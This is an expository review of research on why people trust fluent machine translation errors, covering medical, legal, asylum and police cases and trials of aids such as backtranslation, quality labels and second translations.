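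Fluent output can't easily explain all this satisfaction. The most common translation was from English into Polish, which 27 per cent had needed, compared with 16 per cent for Polish into English. Only six of the 829 respondents gave Polish as their first language. Most of those who showed someone a Polish translation couldn't judge its wording, so they must have relied on something else, perhaps the other person's reaction or the app's reputation.

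One respondent to the 2019 survey used Google Translate to explain legal rights to patients detained under the Mental Health Act, and later learned from an interpreter that the written information was "almost unintelligible". The problem would have been obvious to the patients but not to the person who gave them the text.

Just over half of the professionals used other methods alongside machine translation, and 262 of the 829 involved someone who spoke the language. Many uses were modest. Vieira's *Critical Language Barriers* quotes a supervisor who used machine translation to tell non-English speakers phoning the emergency services that staff were trying to connect them to an interpreter. If the translation was poor, the interpreter could soon correct any misunderstanding.

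By early 2024, little more than a year after ChatGPT's release, 84 of the 829 professionals had asked a chatbot such as ChatGPT for a translation. The share has probably grown since then. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that about half used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024. That figure covers every kind of use, so it doesn't measure how many people translate with chatbots or how much they trust the results.

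People who depend on machine translation may also be less content than these surveys suggest. About 94 per cent of those in the 2019 survey were native English speakers, and only 23 per cent of users had turned to machine translation for lack of a better alternative. A 2020 study by Liebling and colleagues covered US travellers, migrant workers in India and immigrants in the United States. The two migrant groups needed translation most, but mobile apps did not meet their needs. One woman lost her job in the United States because her employer found it too difficult to communicate with her through an app. Her case is very different from being misled by a tool that seems to work, because the app visibly didn't work well enough.

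### Conversations that seemed to go well

In *Understanding and Being Understood*, Robertson and Díaz (2022) based three role plays on the situations that Liebling and colleagues had described. In each of 19 pairs, one person wrote in English and the other in Spanish, Farsi, Tagalog or Igbo. Each pair played a landlord and tenant, a client and cleaner, or a parent and nanny, and had to settle a disagreement and arrange to meet. Google Translate translated their messages, and neither could see the other's original words. Robertson and Díaz interviewed everyone afterwards.

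Participants judged the translations by how well they read and whether the conversation flowed. One English speaker was sure they had understood "a hundred percent of the time". These signs were usually reliable, but not always. In one chat, the parent wrote that a child had a cashew allergy and asked whether the nanny had training with an EpiPen, a device for injecting adrenaline. The nanny, reading in Igbo, thought the parent was saying that the child was stubborn and replied, "I can handle them." The parent took the reply as confirmation and moved on. The nanny told the interviewer that he had understood everything, and discovered the mistake only when he saw the transcript.

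The nanny's answer made sense as a reply to either question, so neither person had any reason to ask again. A vague, friendly reply can leave a mistranslation unnoticed when a puzzling one might have revealed it.

Participants often did nothing even when they noticed a problem. Robertson and Díaz counted 109 responses to confusing messages:

| Response | Times |
|---|---|
| Ignored the confusing part | 60 |
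| Guessed the meaning | 21 |
| Asked for clarification | 20 |
| Replied in general terms, repeated or simplified | 8 |

One Igbo speaker wished his partner a good time, but the translation read "I have a night time." The partner saw that the English was odd, guessed that the speaker meant he was available at night, and carried on. Noticing clumsy wording therefore protects readers only if they act on it.

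Fluent errors also affected how people judged each other. When one English speaker received a message with some Igbo words left in it, he blamed the software. Later his partner, playing a tenant, politely asked when someone could fix the ceiling. The software translated this as "Please hurry up and get someone to fix the ceiling", and he thought the tenant was being abrupt. In the earlier experiment by Gao and colleagues, English speakers blamed their partners less when they believed a machine was translating. This participant knew one was, but the fluent English gave him no reason to think of it.

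Robertson and Díaz found few cases in which someone wrongly believed they had understood a message, but they may have missed some. They went through every message with the bilingual participants, who could compare it with the original. With the English writers, they concentrated on messages the writers had already marked as confusing, and someone who had accepted a fluent mistranslation would have had no reason to mark it. A real parent would also probably have asked more about the allergy, as Robertson and Díaz acknowledge.

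Robertson and Díaz see their results as support for Martindale and Carpuat's 2018 pilot survey, in which a clumsy passage reduced trust and a misleading one apparently did not. The chats do support the claim that readers miss fluent errors that fit the context. But Robertson and Díaz didn't compare fluent and clumsy versions of the same message, so they can't show that fluency itself made anyone more trusting.

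### A greeting that looked like a threat

In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself on Facebook, leaning against a bulldozer in the Israeli settlement of Beitar Illit. His Arabic caption meant "good morning", but Facebook automatically translated it into Hebrew as "attack them". Israeli police arrested him and questioned him for several hours before they realised the mistake and released him, the newspaper Haaretz reported. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. Facebook apologised.

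The case is often used to illustrate the danger of machine translation, but it provides little evidence about fluency. A caption of a word or two is too short to show much fluency, and a clumsier version of the same threat might have alarmed the police just as much. The photograph probably did more to make the mistranslation believable, because the police suspected that the man was planning to use the bulldozer in an attack. Any Arabic speaker could have corrected the error in seconds, but the police arrested him without asking one, so their procedure was as much at fault as the translation.

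Vieira and Al Sharou (2025) note in *Everyday machine translation* that the technology is also especially likely to distort the non-standard language people use in social media posts. Greetings, slang and jokes tend to be short, so readers have little surrounding text to check a translation against.

The mistake came to light because the police questioned the man. If Facebook had instead turned a threat into a greeting, there would have been no arrest, and perhaps no one would have known about the error. Published incidents are therefore a poor guide to how often fluent errors mislead people. They over-represent errors that cause trouble someone can trace to a translation, and the most convincing errors may be the hardest to trace.

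### Medical instructions

An audit avoids this problem by checking every translation in a sample, whether or not anyone complained. In 2019, Khoong and colleagues published one in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used Google Translate to put 100 sets of instructions for patients leaving an emergency department, 647 sentences in all, into Spanish and Chinese. The results were as follows:

| | Spanish | Chinese |
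|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 594 (92%) | 522 (81%) |
| Inaccurate, without potential for significant harm | 38 (6%) | 75 (12%) |
| Inaccurate, with potential for significant harm | 15 (2%) | 50 (8%) |

A patient goes home with a whole set of instructions, about 6.5 sentences on average. If harmful errors fell independently, the chance that a set contained at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.023)^{6.5} \approx 0.14$$

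for Spanish and about 0.41 for Chinese. The real proportions were probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult texts.

These figures describe only what could have happened to patients. Khoong and colleagues didn't test whether patients would believe the wrong sentences, and some of those sentences may have been too odd to follow. A patient might also have remembered what the doctor said, or asked a relative who read English. The system they tested is also old now.

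Newer systems still make mistakes with medical and legal terms, and the better ones can be harder to spot. In Britain, to "section" someone is to detain them in hospital under the Mental Health Act. In late 2024, several systems translated a passage containing the term into Portuguese:

| System | What the Portuguese meant |
|---|---|
| Google Translate | to dry you |
| DeepL and Microsoft's Bing Translator | to be cut or divided into sections |
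| GPT-4, through ChatGPT | to be involuntarily admitted to hospital |

A patient told that the hospital could legally "dry" them would know something was wrong. GPT-4's version is much better and would raise no suspicion, but Brazilian law distinguishes an involuntary admission, which a relative can request, from a compulsory one, which a judge orders. A Brazilian patient might therefore misunderstand their legal position. In Swahili, GPT-4 produced a phrase meaning "to place you under special supervision", which a professional translator judged incorrect. This test of one term can't show how common such errors are, but it does show how a plausible translation can omit the fact that matters most to the patient, in this case that they can't leave.

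Mistakes on official websites can reach many more people. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Virginia health department used Google to translate its website. The English page said no one would be forced to have the vaccine, but the Spanish version said vaccination was not required. A reader could easily take this as the health department's medical advice that they didn't need it. Unlike emergency nurses, who often have no time to get a translation checked, officials had time to ask a Spanish speaker to check the page.

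*Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022) describes how clinicians guard against mistakes in person by translating the output back into the original language, using gestures, and testing whether the patient has understood. Asking a patient to explain the instructions reveals more than asking whether they are clear, a question to which the nanny in the role play would have answered yes.

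### Asylum claims, borders and police

A fluent mistranslation can make a truthful person look dishonest. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported that a US court had rejected the asylum claim of a Pashto-speaking refugee from Afghanistan. She had said in interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but her written statement in English suggested that others had been with her. A translator who later compared the documents found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we".

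A judge reading the English would have seen nothing odd about "we". The judge could see the contradiction, but could explain it more easily by doubting the woman's account than by suspecting a mistranslated pronoun. Someone who knew Pashto could have found the error before the decision by reading the original statement.

In other cases, readers may have no original to compare with the translation. In 2023, the UK government asked asylum seekers from certain countries to complete a questionnaire in English. It suggested that those who couldn't write English use online translation tools. An official might see only the final English and have no way of knowing which words were the applicant's and which were a machine's. The government could not reject a claim on the questionnaire alone, but a translation error could still make the answers appear to contradict a later interview.

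US border officers can use an app called CBP Translate, which runs on Google's technology. A message in the traveller's language promises "proficient communication" and offers a human interpreter instead, but doesn't warn that the translations may be wrong. Officers can switch to an interpreter if they think a translation is inaccurate. This safeguard works best when the translation is clumsy, because an officer who needs the app to understand a traveller will find it hard to notice a mistake in a fluent translation.

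Officials sometimes keep using machine translation even when the problem is obvious. Vieira, O'Hagan and O'Sullivan (2020), in *Understanding the societal impacts of machine translation*, discuss a US immigration officer who used Google Translate to question a Mexican girl in Spanish. The officer read the translated questions aloud with poor pronunciation, and they often made no sense. The officers didn't fully understand the girl's answers, including what she said about her health. Fluency can hardly explain why they carried on without the interpreter they needed.

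Courts have had to decide whether people using machine translation understood each other. In November 2022, police at a bus station in Omaha, Nebraska, used Google Translate to question a Spanish-speaking passenger. The app gave the length of his planned stay as "few weeks, a few days", and he then clarified that he meant days. A second officer, who spoke some Spanish, joined the conversation. The warrant application to search his luggage nevertheless said that he planned to stay "a few days to a few weeks", and his lawyers argued that this made him seem evasive. The police had found fentanyl, and the judge allowed the evidence, partly because everyone had "appeared to understand one another".

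In this case the clumsy phrase prompted a clarification, but the correction wasn't included in the document the court relied on. The judge's test also has a weakness, because the parent and the nanny in the role play appeared to understand each other too. The Omaha police had better grounds for confidence because one of them knew some Spanish and rephrased his questions when the passenger seemed confused.

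Human interpreters can mislead people in the same way. In 2011, a Spanish-speaking man in Portland, Oregon, called an ambulance for his wife and gave his address as 2601 111th Avenue. The interpreter told the operator 2600 101st Avenue, and the ambulance went to the wrong place. The woman stopped breathing while she waited and died three days later. The operator had no reason to doubt the address, because it sounded as plausible as the correct one. A wrong address from a machine would be just as hard to detect, and the quality of the surrounding English would make little difference.

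## Trials of aids that help readers notice errors

The ambulance operator in Portland had nothing to compare the address with. Several research teams have tried giving people a comparison, such as a second translation or a version translated back into their own language. These trials also help explain why people rely on bad translations, since extra evidence should help only if a lack of it was part of the problem.

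Most of the trials involve senders, who understand only the original, so the translation's fluency can't sway them in the usual way.

### Translating it back

People who can't read a translation often check it by backtranslation. For example, an English speaker who has machine-translated a message into Chinese uses the same system to translate it back into English, then compares the result with the original. This requires no knowledge of Chinese, but it tests two translations at once, and either can be wrong.

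Translating a text back into its original language can hide an error. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on finding discrepancies in translated farm machinery manuals, mentions an early test in which "tit for tat" came back perfect from a bad translation. A word-for-word version of an idiom may mean nothing to a foreign reader and still turn back into the original English. A neural system can also repair a garbled sentence during backtranslation, because it tends to produce the most likely English. Some errors leave no trace, such as addressing a stranger with the overfamiliar Spanish "tú", which comes back as "you".

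Translating a text back into its original language can also introduce new errors. *SemMT* (2020) describes a manual check of 500 sentences translated from English into Chinese and back. The researchers found 265 mistranslations, 148 of which involved plurals. Of the other 117, 87 arose in the translation into Chinese and 30 in the translation back, so about a quarter of these 117 would have been false alarms for a sender.

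Suppose that a share $f$ of translations are wrong, that the return trip hides a share $h$ of the errors, and that it damages a share $b$ of the good translations. When the two English texts don't match, the chance that the translation is really wrong is

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{mismatch}) = \frac{f(1-h)}{f(1-h)+(1-f)b}$$

In an invented example, 10 of 100 translations are wrong. Backtranslation hides three of these errors and makes nine of the 90 correct translations look wrong. The sender sees 16 mismatches, of which seven are real errors, and 84 sentences that come back intact, of which three are wrong. A clean backtranslation therefore cuts the risk of an error from 10 per cent to under 4 per cent, but a mismatch is more likely than not to be a false alarm.

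False alarms were common when *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested a way to flag errors in translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Software translated 3,000 English translations back into Pali, compared the results with the originals, and flagged the fifth that matched worst. These contained 139 major errors, so more than three-quarters of the flagged passages had no major errors. The researchers had deliberately included many risky passages, and the share of false alarms would probably be higher in an ordinary sample.

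#### More confidence, similar messages

Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, had 52 English speakers write messages for translation into Czech or Estonian. Each task showed a web form with a prefilled message, such as a special request to a hotel. Participants put the message into their own words and could reword it until they were happy with the translation. Depending on the task, they saw a backtranslation, suggested paraphrases, red highlights on words likely to cause trouble, a combination of these, or no aid. They rated their confidence in each translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers of Czech and Estonian later rated its quality.

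Across 2,486 completed tasks, confidence was about 0.6 points higher with a backtranslation than without one. Translation quality hardly changed, averaging 4.24 out of 5 when a backtranslation was the only aid, compared with 4.19 across all the tasks.

The backtranslations did prompt useful changes. One participant's "I teach my son English" became something about an Englishman in Czech, and adding the word "language" fixed it. When a backtranslation was the only aid, rewording made the final translation match the participant's own words better than earlier attempts had (by 0.33 points), but it also moved those words away from the message on the form (by 0.24 points). The translation ended up only 0.10 points closer to the intended message, which wasn't a significant gain.

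The extra confidence may have been justified, because most of the translations were good. But confidence had a correlation of only 0.14 with quality, so it was a poor guide to whether a particular translation was right. Backtranslation seems to have reassured people in general without helping them much to tell good translations from bad.

#### Doctors who read no Chinese

Senders who can't rewrite a message can still decide whether to use the translation. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) gave 65 doctors in the United States 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, with Google's Chinese translations. The doctors, none of whom knew Chinese, decided whether to give each translation to a patient and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then judged the same sentences again, 35 doctors with backtranslations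 and 30 with labels from software that estimates translation quality. The labels ranged from "consistent with the source" to "preserves only some of the meaning".

Mehandru and colleagues combined accuracy and confidence in one score. For $S$ sentences, with $c_s$ as the confidence rating for sentence $s$, it is

$$\text{confidence-weighted accuracy} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \pm\frac{c_s}{5}$$

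with a plus sign for a right decision and a minus sign for a wrong one. Someone who is always right and always very confident scores 1, and someone who tosses a coin scores about 0. The average rose from 0.112 to 0.196 with the labels, but only from 0.079 to 0.086 with backtranslations, which wasn't a significant change.

For the most dangerous errors the result was the reverse. These are the shares of doctors who decided correctly about some of them:

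| Instruction | Risk from the mistranslation | With backtranslation | With quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surgeons drained your knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| How often to take two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Which drugs to take after a seizure | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Drink fluids to stay hydrated | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The labels were often misleading. Bilingual doctors had judged nine of the translations to carry at least a moderate risk, and the software gave seven of them one of its two better labels. A doctor who reads that a translation "retains most of the meaning" has good reason to give it to the patient. A backtranslation gives the doctor some content to judge, and a doctor has the training to see that a garbled drug instruction is dangerous.

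Backtranslation may also have made the doctors more suspicious of all translations. They did better than the label group on bad translations but worse on good ones. Catching more errors doesn't by itself show that they were better at telling good translations from bad, since a doctor who rejected every translation would catch every error. In an emergency department, the extra caution may still be worthwhile if an interpreter is available.

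The doctors preferred the labels to backtranslation. They rated how confident they would be using the system in their work at 2.6 out of 5 with the labels and 1.6 with backtranslation, but they let more of the dangerous errors through with the labels.

### Pointing out an error or letting people find it

A more recent trial compared four aids. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers in the United States who knew little or no Spanish, and analysed the answers of 72. The participants imagined passing official Covid-19 guidance to a Spanish-speaking neighbour. For each of 20 sentences, they saw the English and the Spanish and decided whether the translation was safe to share or needed checking by a bilingual person. They then decided again with the help of one of these aids:

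- highlights on the Spanish words that software considered wrong, coloured by how serious the error seemed
- a short assessment of the translation, written in English by the language model Llama 3
- a backtranslation by Google Translate
- a table of questions about the English sentence, with one set of answers taken from the original and another from the backtranslation, coloured to show whether the answers matched

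Five bilingual people had judged the translations beforehand, and the researchers chose ten safe ones and ten unsafe ones. Each aid went to 18 participants, who made 360 decisions between them:

| | Highlights | Written assessment | Backtranslation | Question table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before the aid | 59.3% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 65.9% |
| Correct with the aid | 64.7% | 69.3% | 71.6% | 76.5% |
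| Changed from wrong to right | 14.4% | 19.2% | 18.9% | 18.9% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 10.0% | 13.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% |
| Unsafe translations accepted with the aid | 45.4% | 31.9% | 37.8% | 31.3% |

(The changes don't quite match the accuracy figures, but the gaps are about one percentage point at most.)

Ki and colleagues call a change from right to wrong "over-reliance", meaning over-reliance on the aid. This includes cases where someone decided not to share a good translation because of the aid. The bottom row is closer to over-reliance on the translation itself. Without an aid, participants accepted 49.1 per cent of the unsafe translations.

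The improvements were significant for every aid except the highlights. Participants understood the English and could not have been swayed by the style of the Spanish, so their earlier mistakes came at least partly from a lack of evidence. No group reconsidered its answers without an aid, so some of the gain may have come from taking a second look. But the highlights group gained only about five points, which suggests that a second look doesn't explain the gain of about 11 points for backtranslations and tables.

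Users of the question table had the highest final accuracy, but they had also started ahead, and backtranslation improved accuracy by about as much. The difference in final accuracy between the two aids wasn't significant. The table's advantage may be that it replaces one vague comparison with a few specific ones. One participant liked how it brought out small differences, such as something being described as mild in one text and severe in the other, which are easy to miss when comparing whole sentences.

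The highlights failed because they marked words in Spanish, which the participants couldn't read. One participant complained that it was pointless to be told a word was wrong without being told what it meant. Another thought only people who already knew Spanish would find the highlights helpful.

Participants corrected as many wrong decisions with the written assessments as with the backtranslations and tables, but they also reversed far more right ones. An assessment is fluent text about a translation, and users can't check it any better than the translation itself. With a backtranslation or a table, they could see the discrepancy and decide whether it mattered. Participants still rated the assessments as helpful as the tables (4.39 out of 5 for both).

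The trial probably overstates how well backtranslation works, and also the table, which is built on backtranslation. Its errors came from a collection in which researchers had deliberately altered good human translations, for instance by changing or leaving out a detail, and not from a machine. The altered text is usually correct Spanish with the wrong meaning, and a competent system will carry that meaning back into English. Real mistranslations can be garbled in ways that backtranslation repairs, which hides the error. A table can also miss an error that none of its questions covers, and there were fewer than three questions per sentence on average.

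This also makes it hard to explain why people still accepted some unsafe translations. Participants may have ignored a visible discrepancy, or the aid may not have shown one. Telling these apart requires knowing what each aid revealed about each error, and the published accuracy figures don't include that.

Still, the results of another trial support asking specific questions, which can reveal an error such as a wrong appointment time in a translation that is very good overall. Even among the best third of the speech translations that Attanasio and colleagues studied, the share of questions that a Portuguese speaker could answer strongly predicted how usable the sender found a translation, while a bilingual person's overall quality score barely did.

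#### When people can read the highlights

Han and colleagues tested highlights on people who could read the highlighted words. The 45 participants played a game in which they could pay to replace doubtful sentences. Fifteen had no aid, 15 saw suspected errors highlighted in the English, and 15 saw a transcript of the spoken French, produced by the same system.

| | No aid | Highlights | Transcript |
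|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 64.6% | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Average final score | 46.9 | 38.5 | 49.8 |

People who saw highlights got the most answers right but earned the fewest points, because they tended to replace any highlighted sentence. This happened even though the software worked from a correct English version of what the speaker had said, which it wouldn't have in real life.

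The transcripts seem to have helped people with intermediate French most. Intermediate speakers averaged 56.7 with a transcript and 30.0 with no aid. Fluent speakers did worse with a transcript (54.2 against 71.0), perhaps because they read it instead of listening closely. People with basic French also scored slightly lower with one. These subgroups had only four to seven members each, so one or two people could have produced any of the differences. But the pattern fits Mao and colleagues' finding that showing the source on screen helps only people who can use it.

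### Giving readers a second translation

A second translation into their own language is useful to ordinary readers, who can't use backtranslation because they don't know the source language. Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested this on 26 analysts at a US intelligence agency. The analysts' normal work includes skimming material translated from languages they don't know and deciding what a human translator should look at.

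The trial used 61 reader comments from Persian-language news sites, about either the war in Ukraine or Hezbollah and ISIS. Analysts marked each comment as relevant or not. For relevant comments, they said which side or group the comment was about and whether the writer was for or against it. They also rated their confidence. Two Persian-speaking analysts had supplied the correct answers from the originals.

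Twelve analysts saw a translation by NLLB-200, a neural system that covers 200 languages, and 14 saw that translation plus one by SYSTRAN, a commercial neural system. In half of their tasks, all the analysts also saw the output of Motrans, an older dictionary-based system used in US intelligence. Its translations are unpolished and almost word for word. It gives alternatives such as "who/when" when a word is ambiguous, and it rendered one misspelled phrase as "long live+Hizbollah".

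With one neural translation, analysts correctly identified the subject of a comment nearly 80 per cent of the time and the writer's stance 70.5 per cent of the time. On stance, they scored 72.5 per cent when the translation conveyed at least the gist and 67.7 per cent when it didn't. The gap is surprisingly small. The rest of the conversation probably helped them understand some badly translated comments, and short, sarcastic or ambiguous comments may have been hard to judge even when translated well.

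Martindale and Carpuat report how much the extra translations multiplied the odds of being right:

| Added to one neural translation | Relevance | Subject | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second neural translation | × 2.26 | × 1.61 (not significant) | × 1.58 (not significant) |
| Word-for-word translation | × 1.52 | × 1.74 | × 1.29 (not significant) |

An analyst who judged relevance correctly 75 per cent of the time would be right about 87 per cent of the time with a second neural translation, 82 per cent with a word-for-word one, and 84 per cent with both. Adding both was therefore no better than adding the second neural translation alone, and the third version may have been a distraction.

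A second translation helps readers notice errors because two systems are unlikely to make the same one. Suppose two systems each get 20 sentences in 100 wrong, independently of each other. Both will be right in 64 sentences and both wrong in four. If they make the same error in one of those four, the two versions will agree in 65 sentences and be right in 64 of them. The reader will see a disagreement in the other 35. These disagreements can warn readers of errors, as clumsy wording used to, even when both versions are fluent.

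This depends on the systems making different mistakes, so Martindale and Carpuat chose two with different training data. Two translations from one language model might easily share an error, as might translations from two models trained on much the same text.

The choice of comments also favoured the extra translations, so the benefit in everyday use could well be smaller. Every set included some comments that the first system translated misleadingly and the second translated adequately, and some where the word-for-word version was the adequate one. The results for stance weren't significant, but the estimates were positive, so a larger study might find an improvement. For now, Martindale and Carpuat advise agencies not to base reports on machine translation unless someone who knows the language has checked it.

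Only 35 per cent of the analysts liked using Motrans alone, but 85 per cent liked having it beside a neural translation, so their opinions don't suggest that readers simply dislike clumsy text. One analyst described looking up the literal translation of a word and putting it in the right place in the smoother version. It makes sense to take the meaning of the sentence from the fluent text and the names from the clumsy one.

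#### Confidence that followed accuracy

When analysts were more confident, their odds of judging relevance correctly were roughly three times as high, and they were also more likely to be right about subject and stance. A second neural translation made analysts both more confident and more accurate, whereas the backtranslations in the study by Zouhar and colleagues had raised only confidence.

Martindale and Carpuat describe the analysts as well calibrated, but their result shows resolution rather than calibration, because the analysts could still have been overconfident or underconfident overall. Still, people who trusted every fluent translation equally would not have produced this pattern, so it counts against the idea that fluency makes all readers uncritical.

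These weren't typical readers, though. They had at least three months' experience of this kind of work, and fewer than half felt safe relying on any single system to get the right information. They also saw each comment within a conversation. The museum visitors, whose confidence barely changed when a translation was harmful, saw isolated sentences and mostly had no professional reason to be suspicious.

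### Teaching people to check

Aids work only in software that includes them, so several researchers favour teaching people instead. Savoldi and colleagues describe machine translation literacy, an idea they credit to Bowker and Ciro (2019), as a digital skill that helps people work around a system's limits. Much of it, such as writing short sentences and avoiding idioms, is more useful to senders than to readers, who can't change the original.

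Readers who lack a strategy for checking translations, as many museum visitors did, might learn one through practice. Xiao and colleagues suggest turning tasks like theirs into training tools, because experiencing the consequences of an error led visitors to reconsider using the translator. Han and colleagues propose the same for their game. But players with basic French, who hadn't improved with practice, tended to replace more and more sentences, which protected them from penalties but used up the reward. So practice with feedback may make people who don't know the language more cautious without helping them tell which translations are wrong.

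Even people trained in translation may miss errors when they see only the translated text. In *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026) gave more than 100 translation students in Melbourne and Tarragona an Australian earthquake leaflet that ChatGPT had translated into their first language, Chinese or Spanish. Without seeing the English, the students answered multiple-choice questions about what they should do according to the leaflet.

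The original English warning was not to use a doorway (as shelter) unless it was strong and close by. The Spanish version used the word for a door. Only 44 per cent of the Spanish speakers understood that the warning was about sheltering, while others thought they were being told not to open a door or not to walk through one. The Chinese version did not mention the door frame, and a third of the Chinese speakers misunderstood it.

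The students could also answer "not sure", but on the questions that allowed only one answer, they chose it only ten times and gave 123 wrong answers. This suggests that the translations had misled most of these readers rather than puzzled them, although some may have been guessing. Ayvazyan and colleagues had shortened the leaflet to concentrate the passages they thought were wrong or unclear, so the error rates are weak evidence about the original translation as a whole.

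The researchers had more success changing the translation than relying on the reader. They asked ChatGPT to list the features of the best warning texts in each language and then revise its translation accordingly, which made the instructions considerably easier to understand and act on. They still want a person to revise such messages before publication, partly to catch the remaining errors and partly so that someone is responsible.
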